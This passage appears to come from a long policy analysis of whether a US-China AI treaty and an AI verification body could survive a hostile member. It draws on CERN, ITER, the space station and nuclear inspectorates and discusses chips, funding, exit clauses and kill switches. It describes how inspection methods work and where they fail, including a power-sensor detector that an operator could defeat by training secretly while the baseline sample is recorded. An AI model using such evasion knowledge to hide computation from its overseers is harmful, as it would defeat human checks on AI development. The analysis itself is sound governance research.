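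China can also hurt the United States, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which many electronics and defence companies need. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them, then suspended most of these a few weeks later as part of a trade truce. This episode is the best evidence that the two countries restrain each other. But neither country's supply of chips or rare earths depends on belonging to an AI organisation, so leaving one would not cut it off. A partner that left the space station, by contrast, would have lost the other's electricity or propulsion. An AI treaty would have to deliberately create a similar link between membership and something each country needs.

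### Could chips play the part of propulsion and power?

| Supply | Who depends on it | What a cutoff would do |
|---|---|---|
| American electricity on the station | The Russian segment | Cause a power shortage within hours |
| Russian propulsion on the station | The whole station | Make steering unreliable, and lead to re-entry in a year or two |
| Computing rented abroad | Chinese AI companies | Remove up to about 30% of their computing power at once |
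| New Nvidia chips | Chinese AI companies | Slow their growth, while installed chips keep working |
| Advanced chipmaking machines | Chinese chipmakers | Keep their chips less powerful for years |
| Rare earths | Manufacturers in America, Europe and Asia | Cause shortages once stocks run out |

A chip is more like one of ITER's magnets than like the space station's electricity, because the supplier cannot easily cut off access to it after delivery. Rented computing is the closest match to the station's electricity, because the owner of a data centre can disconnect a customer in minutes. Chinese companies use American chips this way in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere.

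The United States has started to restrict this supply too. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule that stops data centres abroad from providing Chinese clients with significant computing power without an American licence. The Commerce Department said it wanted to prevent companies from getting around existing controls through third countries (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors, "It sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data centre plans (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026).

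The loss could be large. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that Chinese companies would have access to the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The Epoch AI analyses suggest that each of Huawei's chips has between half and three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. If so, a million H100s would provide about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026.

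NASA and Roscosmos never cut each other off on the space station, and Congress repeatedly changed the law so that NASA could keep paying Russia. With AI, the United States is restricting supply to slow a competitor, and it has no joint project with that competitor that either country might want to exempt from the restrictions.

### Are export controls using up the dependence?

Political decisions are reducing China's dependence on American chips faster than technical progress is. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June that Huawei and other local chipmakers had taken the lead in their home market, where Nvidia had a 55% share in 2025. Beijing has urged companies to buy Chinese chips. It also withheld approval to bring in about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. China's government seems to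 prefer a shortage of chips to depending on the United States for them.

Chinese companies are less ready for this than their government. SMIC, the country's top chipmaker, is already running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Many developers have built their tools around Nvidia's software. One researcher estimated that moving an established project to Huawei's chips could add at least 50% to its time and cost, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which drew on South China Morning Post reporting.

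Memory is another bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. China probably won't have its own version of the most advanced chipmaking machines until after 2030. China's dependence could therefore last into the early 2030s, long enough to matter for an agreement the two governments sign in the next few years.

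But the United States has already used up much of its power to threaten China's chip supply, because each new restriction leaves less to cut off. It could still offer to restore the supply as a reward for accepting inspections. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would get more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. The council uses this estimate to argue against exports, but the estimate is also evidence that chips would be a valuable reward, although they would also help China compete.

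Another weakness of chips as a substitute for the station's propulsion and power is that they give only one side leverage. If the United States broke an AI agreement, China could not retaliate by cutting off American computing. It could restrict rare earths, but that would be a much broader economic fight.

### Would a shared machine keep the members together?

An advanced AI laboratory is expensive enough to give governments a reason to share one. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that CERN, ITER and the space station all have high fixed costs that no university could afford, nor could some countries. The same is increasingly true of the most advanced AI.

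Past spending would give members less reason to stay in an AI laboratory than in CERN, though. CERN dug its present tunnel in the 1980s and expects to use it until about 2041. AI chips lose value much faster, because newer ones come out so often. Nvidia has already released two generations since the H100 of 2022. The laboratory would have to buy new chips every few years, and each purchase would give a reluctant member a chance to stop paying.

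A host government that quarrelled with its partners could also run a shared data centre by itself, whereas part of a tokamak is of little use to anyone. A departing member with access to the laboratory's models could take copies, which is impossible with a collider. Members would therefore have less to lose by leaving than ITER's members do, and the host might even gain from a break.

### Military secrets and private owners

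The space station is the best evidence that a project can last even when its technology is sensitive. Rockets that carry crews share much of their technology with missiles, but the partners could work together partly because each kept control of its own modules and supplied services to the others. Countries might take a similar approach to AI, keeping their models at home and sharing only the results of safety tests.

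The dispute over distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) suggests that even this would be difficult. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from the models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

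China's foreign ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" but also called for more cooperation on AI, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Its commerce ministry was harsher, calling distillation common practice worldwide, accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power and threatening countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in China's state-run Global Times.

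Whether or not the accusations are true, the American government now treats a commercial chatbot's ordinary answers as something to protect from China. CERN's treaty requires it to publish its results, and no government has had a similar reason to object. This is probably the biggest difference between AI and the three projects.

CERN owns its collider, but private companies own the most advanced AI models. Chatham House notes that a CERN-like body studying the safety of these models would need privileged access to them and their training data. Governments could require this access by law, but a government that signed an AI treaty could not assume that its companies would cooperate.

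Companies sometimes favour closer ties. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was among the most vocal supporters in Washington of continuing to sell chips to China, but he did not prevent the November rule. The Singaporean economist Tan Kong Yam told Kok and colleagues that China cannot depend on "the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders".

### Do scientists or slow schedules help?

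Chinese and Western AI researchers do have contact with each other. Senior scientists from both sides, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. American and Chinese researchers also still collaborate on AI research more generally.

However, these contacts are looser than those at CERN, where thousands of physicists share the same detectors and sign the same papers. Many leading AI researchers work for companies that keep their best methods secret. Even at CERN, physicists could help individual Russian colleagues stay, but governments decided whether the agreement with Russia would continue. A similar community of AI researchers could soften a political break but probably not prevent one.

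The older projects moved slowly enough to recover from political ruptures. CERN was able to hand over the Russian institutes' work, and a quarrel of a few months rarely matters to ITER, whose main experiments are more than a decade away. Part of AI development moves at a similar pace, because countries need years to build chip factories and power supplies, so an agreement about hardware might be able to keep up with it.

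AI models change much faster than accelerators, reactors or space stations. The American agencies' list of models that Chinese companies allegedly distilled runs from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, a span of less than a year. A member of the space station must give a year's notice before leaving, and the station changes very little in that time. If an AI body had the same rule, several generations of models could come out before a departing country's membership ended. The speed also makes leaving more tempting, because a country that broke the rules might gain a useful lead within months, whereas no country could have beaten CERN to the Higgs boson by leaving in 2010.

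### What defenders and critics of the analogies argue

Defenders of the CERN comparison mostly admire how CERN is organised. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, calls CERN's binding convention a "tried-and-tested model" for big science and argues that Europe's plans for AI fall short of it. The convention has protected CERN's funding and membership well, but CERN's members want to share their findings, and the convention offers little help in persuading reluctant members to do so.

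Some supporters accept that they cannot copy CERN directly. The Centre for Future Generations warns that the research structure of its proposed laboratory "cannot be a copy-paste", and models it on agencies like ARPA, the American defence research funder. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, also likes the idea of a CERN for AI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says the main obstacle is that nobody has a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and governments.

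A paper published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, is more sceptical. It points out that some proposals leave unclear whether the goal is safer AI or more capable AI, and it warns that the parallel could create "a false sense" that people already know how to build the right organisation. The criticism is fair, because a European laboratory that develops competitive models and a world body that studies their risks would need different members and secrecy rules.

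The argument over an "IAEA for AI" is mainly about what inspectors could count. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage thinks computing may be easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because there is "only one TSMC and one ASML" but nine nuclear powers. The estimate of Horinger's capacity gives this some support, since outsiders worked out roughly how much computing the Chinese site had without entering it. But the range of the estimate was wide, which shows why inspectors would want to go inside.

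Critics reply that chips are a poor analogue for uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the comparison raises false hopes of controlling who gets advanced models. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% has good reason to suspect a weapon. But the same AI chips can run a hospital's software or help design a cyberattack, so counting them shows only how much computing a country could do, not how it uses them.

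*Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, adds that nobody has established credible paths by which AI could destroy the world, whereas the danger from nuclear weapons is well understood. Inspectors would therefore be less sure what to look for. An agreement could avoid part of this problem by limiting something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, but the limit might be the wrong one. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, say that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons distorts the discussion of regulation.

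Brundage also concedes that good inspectors can establish the facts without resolving the conflict. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran in June 2025, but Israel and the United States bombed the country anyway.

### Shared research and shared restraint

Members of CERN and ITER gain from what the others contribute to shared research, and one that leaves gives up its say in decisions and, at ITER, its claim to the results. An agreement not to train AI models above a certain size would require members to limit their own work. Each member would gain if the others complied, but it might gain more by secretly breaking the rule, and a member that left would be free to train larger models. The reasons for staying in a research project therefore don't automatically apply to a treaty that limits AI.

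People who want a CERN for AI safety can reasonably answer that they are proposing research rather than restraint. Sastry and colleagues treat a "CERN for AI Safety" as a separate option from a laboratory that builds more powerful models. The United States and China would each benefit if the other's developers could control their systems better. In principle, the two countries could publish a method for detecting when a model deceives its users, without revealing how to make the model more capable.

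*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares the risks of cooperating in four areas. It concludes that research on verifying agreements and on shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to do together. Sharing tests of whether a model can help someone make biological or nuclear weapons is more dangerous, because the tests involve information that governments keep secret.

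The boundary between safety and capability is not always clear. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as safety research but also helped turn language models into popular products. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint safety research could spread technology with military uses and give leading companies less reason to do their own. It recommends careful limits on membership and strong information security, which would make a joint project less like CERN.

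A joint laboratory could come close to CERN's openness if it studied general methods and publicly available models. This would be useful, but it might exclude the secret models that worry people most. Ho and colleagues note that a safety project would not have to be intergovernmental, so researchers could start one without waiting for a treaty. However, no participant would have to apply what it learned, so a company in a hurry could still release an unsafe model.

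Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for AGI. If that is right, China might give up less than the United States would by forgoing AGI. But Chan also said that China is developing every layer of AI itself, from chips to applications, which reduces its need for partners.

So far the United States and China have agreed only on the easier kind of cooperation. On 26 September 2026 they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel did not require either country to give up models or chips. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the American rule on rented computing, and left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness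 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

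## What rules would help an AI verification body outlast a hostile member?

The most useful rules would let an AI verification body collect money, make decisions and publish findings without the hostile member's consent. The records of CERN, ITER and the inspectorates contain evidence for most of these rules, but each has a drawback, often that fewer governments would want to join. No rule could keep inspectors in a country that had told them to leave, so the body would need information from outside that country. It would need this quickly, because a large training run takes only a few months.

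### How could inspectors check what AI chips are doing?

Most proposals start with chips, because advanced AI needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at about 90%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that chipmakers register their production facilities with a central verifier. Inspectors could then visit data centres, count the chips and install their own cameras to check that nobody moved or swapped them. These inspections would require no new technology, but inspectors would need permission to enter.

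Counting chips does not show what they are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to find out: security features inside the chips could log their work, taps could read the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure things like power use. Three other methods rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The researchers think that each of the six could eventually verify an agreement by itself, and that using several would make cheating harder.

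The technical methods for verification are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect the security features in current AI chips to be hackable. They point out that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Fixing such flaws could require replacing millions of chips.

Sensors outside the chip avoid that problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to measure the electric current an AI chip drew during 23.4 hours of varied work. Kimpson fitted a detector to permitted work only, then tried five ways of disguising forbidden training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time segments containing such training. When training alternated with ordinary use, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

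The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate on every chip, a 10,000-chip data centre would give inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A bigger weakness is that the detector needs a genuine sample of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the sample, the detector can miss later training without any warning.

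*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for more research and testing before the two countries settle on any method.

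Companies could start reporting their use of computing power without a treaty. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that they regularly report how much they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Some uses of AI would be much harder to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

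### What would still work after a break?

| Method | What it can show | After the state stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who has how many chips | Old entries remain, and foreign suppliers can still report sales |
| Data-centre inspections and cameras | Whether the declared chips are still there | Only the last count and recordings remain |
| Features inside the chips | What the chips computed | Reports stop, unless the chips need outside approval to run |
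| Network taps and power sensors | Whether the work matches the declaration | Data stop when the operator unplugs the equipment |
| Whistleblowers | Secret chips, sites and training runs | People can still come forward, at greater risk |
| Satellites and national intelligence | Large sites, their power supply and heat | Both continue, but reveal little about how the chips are used |

The methods that survive are mostly better at finding chips than at showing what the chips do, and they work best on large sites. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, say that a site with more than 10,000 H100-class chips usually has a large footprint, electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature. But their draft would ban undeclared groups of more than 16 of these chips. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would exceed the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ calculations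 in about a month, and satellites could easily miss them. Sales records, electricity data or a whistleblower would have to reveal a site that small.

In their summary of an interview, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Even 1% of the AI chips that Nvidia will make in 2026 is about 60,000 chips, though they may be spread among many owners.

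A chip register would also lose value fastest where a country makes its own chips. Foreign suppliers could tell the body what they had sold to China, but not what Huawei had made there. Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. MIRI's draft would require members to protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

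The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without another country's help. This would be a useful backup if a member stopped cooperating, but agencies rarely publish their evidence, so a government that distrusted the United States could not check an accusation based on it.

### How long could the money last?

Assessed contributions, like CERN's subscriptions, would make a verification body harder to defund than voluntary ones would. But governments would have to commit to long-term funding before they knew how useful the inspections would be. Members could still pay late, so the body would also need a reserve.

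In a hypothetical example, a body spends 100 a year, has a reserve of 50 and receives 25 a year from one member. If that member stops paying, the reserve covers the gap for two years. If two such members stop, it covers the gap for one. Once the reserve runs out, the remaining members have to pay more or accept fewer inspections. Replacing one member's money would raise their payments by a third, and replacing two members' money would double them.

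Building the reserve would also cost money. If the body set aside 5 a year, it would need ten years to save 50. Governments can be reluctant to leave money idle, as CERN's members were before its collider went over budget.

A long notice period makes the reserve last longer if the departing member keeps paying. With twelve months' notice, the body in the example would have three years to adjust after the announcement instead of two. Debts that remain due after a member leaves could extend that time further. ITER's departing members still owe their construction share, but a hostile government may refuse to pay. A deposit on joining would be safer, though it would make membership more expensive from the start.

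### Why notice does not protect access

A reserve fund can cover a member's missed payments, but it can't make up for missed inspections. If a forbidden training run takes four months, a state could complete three in a row during a twelve-month notice period. The notice would help only if inspectors could keep working until it ended, and North Korea ordered international inspectors out before it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty. If a state did the same to AI inspectors, the other members would know from old records how many chips it had on the day the inspectors left, but not what it trained afterwards.

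Breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach a forbidden capability after it stops complying, matters more. A country could begin at once if its data centres were already running, but would need longer if it had to build one. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site allows twelve months.

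Limits on the number of advanced chips a country keeps at home could therefore help the other members more than a longer notice period would. But they would be much harder to negotiate, because ordinary businesses use the same chips.

### Who joins, and who can block a decision?

Britain kept its place at CERN but lost its place in ITER, where it was a member only through Euratom. An AI verification body could avoid that problem by having countries join directly. A quarrel between the Dutch government and the EU, for example, should not then interrupt the body's access to ASML, the maker of chipmaking machines. But the body would have to satisfy more governments and persuade more parliaments. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would also find it very difficult to join directly, because China opposes its membership of organisations of states. The body might need to give Taiwan a special status or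 sign a contract with TSMC itself.

An accused member should not be able to stop an investigation. The chemical weapons organisation could name the culprits in Syria because two-thirds of the votes cast were enough to overrule Russia. But a government that loses such a vote may retaliate by cutting access, as Iran did with the nuclear inspectors.

MIRI's draft would make inspections easy to block. The governing council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and inspecting a suspected site would need consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The draft borrows this kind of inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

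The veto may be realistic, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept a body that could outvote it. MIRI's draft partly makes up for it by letting each country run its own verification effort and giving both governments everything the body's technical staff learn. If China blocked a visit, the United States would at least have the same evidence as the inspectors. Once the council approved an inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site.

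### Should the members be able to expel a cheat?

ITER's lack of an expulsion clause has kept Russia in the project despite the war, and China might want the same protection before opening its data centres to a body full of American allies. But a rule that stopped a majority from expelling China for political reasons would also protect a member that secretly broke the agreement.

That trade-off is less severe for a verification body than for a laboratory, because expelling a member that cheats would only free it from inspections. It may be better to prohibit expulsion but let the other members suspend a member's rights. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did this in 2021, when it suspended Syria's vote while keeping it bound by its obligations.

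An AI body could also suspend a member's access to other countries' data, since a hostile government might stay mainly to learn where its rivals keep their chips. But such data are one of the few benefits an inspectorate can offer its members, as the nuclear-test monitoring network does. A suspended member would have less to lose by leaving, so the others would need to reserve suspension for serious violations.

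Giving the body no power to suspend members would be simpler and might reassure rivals that nobody could use the rules against them. But a member under investigation could then keep voting on the budget and senior appointments, and might use those votes to weaken the inspectors.

### Equipment, suppliers and a way back

An AI verification body should operate its own cameras and sensors and send the data out of the host country immediately, so that it could not lose recordings the way nuclear inspectors lost those stored in Iran. The host could still unplug the equipment, but the other members would know exactly when it had done so.

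A detailed live feed from a data centre could reveal how a company trains its models. Baker and colleagues discuss systems that would test models and data without showing them to the inspectors, and report only a result such as "pass" or "fail". These would protect secrets better, but if a member later disputed a result, the inspectors would have little other evidence to support it.

The equipment should also come from more than one supplier. The break with Russia stranded Europe's Mars rover, whereas NASA had American spacecraft to fall back on at the space station. An AI body that bought all its sensors from the United States or China would depend on that government for repairs and would struggle to convince the other that the sensors had not been rigged. Two sets of suppliers would cost more. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial verification hardware for a US-China deal in the single-digit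 billions of dollars, which presumably doesn't include a second set of suppliers.

Another disadvantage of spare suppliers is that they remove some of the mutual dependence that kept the space station's partners together. This is probably worth accepting for an inspectorate, since a government that wants to hide something will not stay just because the inspectors use its sensors.

If a member leaves anyway, a more limited relationship could preserve some contact. CERN still works with the Dubna institute, and about half the countries that have left international organisations eventually returned. A former member of an AI body might attend technical meetings, report accidents and keep a named official whom inspectors could call. This would make a return quicker and might prevent a misunderstanding in the meantime. But it could also make leaving easier, and Dubna's links to missile makers show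 why the relationship should exclude sensitive technology.

### What draft treaties say about leaving

MIRI's draft has no end date. A member could leave if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, wording that closely follows the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would have to give 12 months' notice, the same as under the Outer Space Treaty, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. During that year it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that they could not readily find a precedent for such demanding terms.

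No country would find this attractive, because a government that had come to distrust the agreement would have to disarm before leaving, while the remaining members kept their monitored chips. A government that foresaw this might never sign, and one that had already signed might prefer to cheat quietly or leave without notice.

Finke recommends much easier terms. He gives the example of a country outside the agreement that suddenly buys enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be free to respond before it was finished, so he suggests four months' notice. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. Members could accept a longer period if they could reliably anticipate such a project.

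Easy exit makes joining less risky for governments that expect their views on AI to change. Finke's proposal would apply the restrictions for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out when they could safely be relaxed, and would let members withdraw early only in extraordinary circumstances. But companies could use a fixed period to prepare to race once the limits expired, and New START's expiry left no limits in place. An agreement that continued unless members voted to end it would avoid a sudden lapse, as the default renewal of CERN's agreement with Dubna did.

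Countries might still be able to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country usually cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it, the treaty's nature implies that right, or all parties agree. But it can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke thinks those conditions could be met if a country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

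Another proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes a hypothetical American-Chinese deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapsed. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but includes no procedures for making decisions. That would be a serious gap if the two governments disagreed about whether one had broken the rules.

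### Can any clause bind a great power?

Sceptics think exit clauses matter little when the departing country is the United States or China. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had no end date, yet the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations. Finke assumes that great powers would follow an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, unless members could physically stop each other's AI development. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken a rule, but not why it should keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change.

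Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is partly why their draft allows sabotage or force as a last resort. But the threat of force is least believable against the countries that matter most, because attacking American or Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers.

They also list three physical restraints that their draft does not include:

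- Kill switches would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's large groups of chips.
- Licence locks would stop chips from working unless several countries kept approving them.
- Key data centres could be in other countries, which could seize or destroy them if a member left.

These are closer to the space station's mutual dependence than any legal clause is, because a country that left would lose its computing power. But they would also give a hostile member new ways to coerce the others. A government that had to approve everyone's chips could threaten to switch off hospitals and banks in a dispute over something else. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which the owner approves its own chips and the other side only sees the approvals. That is much safer for the owner, but it would not stop the chips after a break.

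A different approach is to make staying more valuable. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten China with throttling and give that up in exchange for a deal that paces AI development in both countries. The threat might get China to negotiate, but an agreement signed under pressure would probably last only as long as the pressure did. Lasting access to chips and a fair share of the benefits would give China a better reason to stay, though many American officials would see this as helping a competitor.

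How a deal ends could matter as much as whether it lasts. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the concern that if a long pause broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no pause. If so, members would need to agree in advance what to do in the first weeks after a departure, including who would examine the satellite images and which limits the remaining members would keep.
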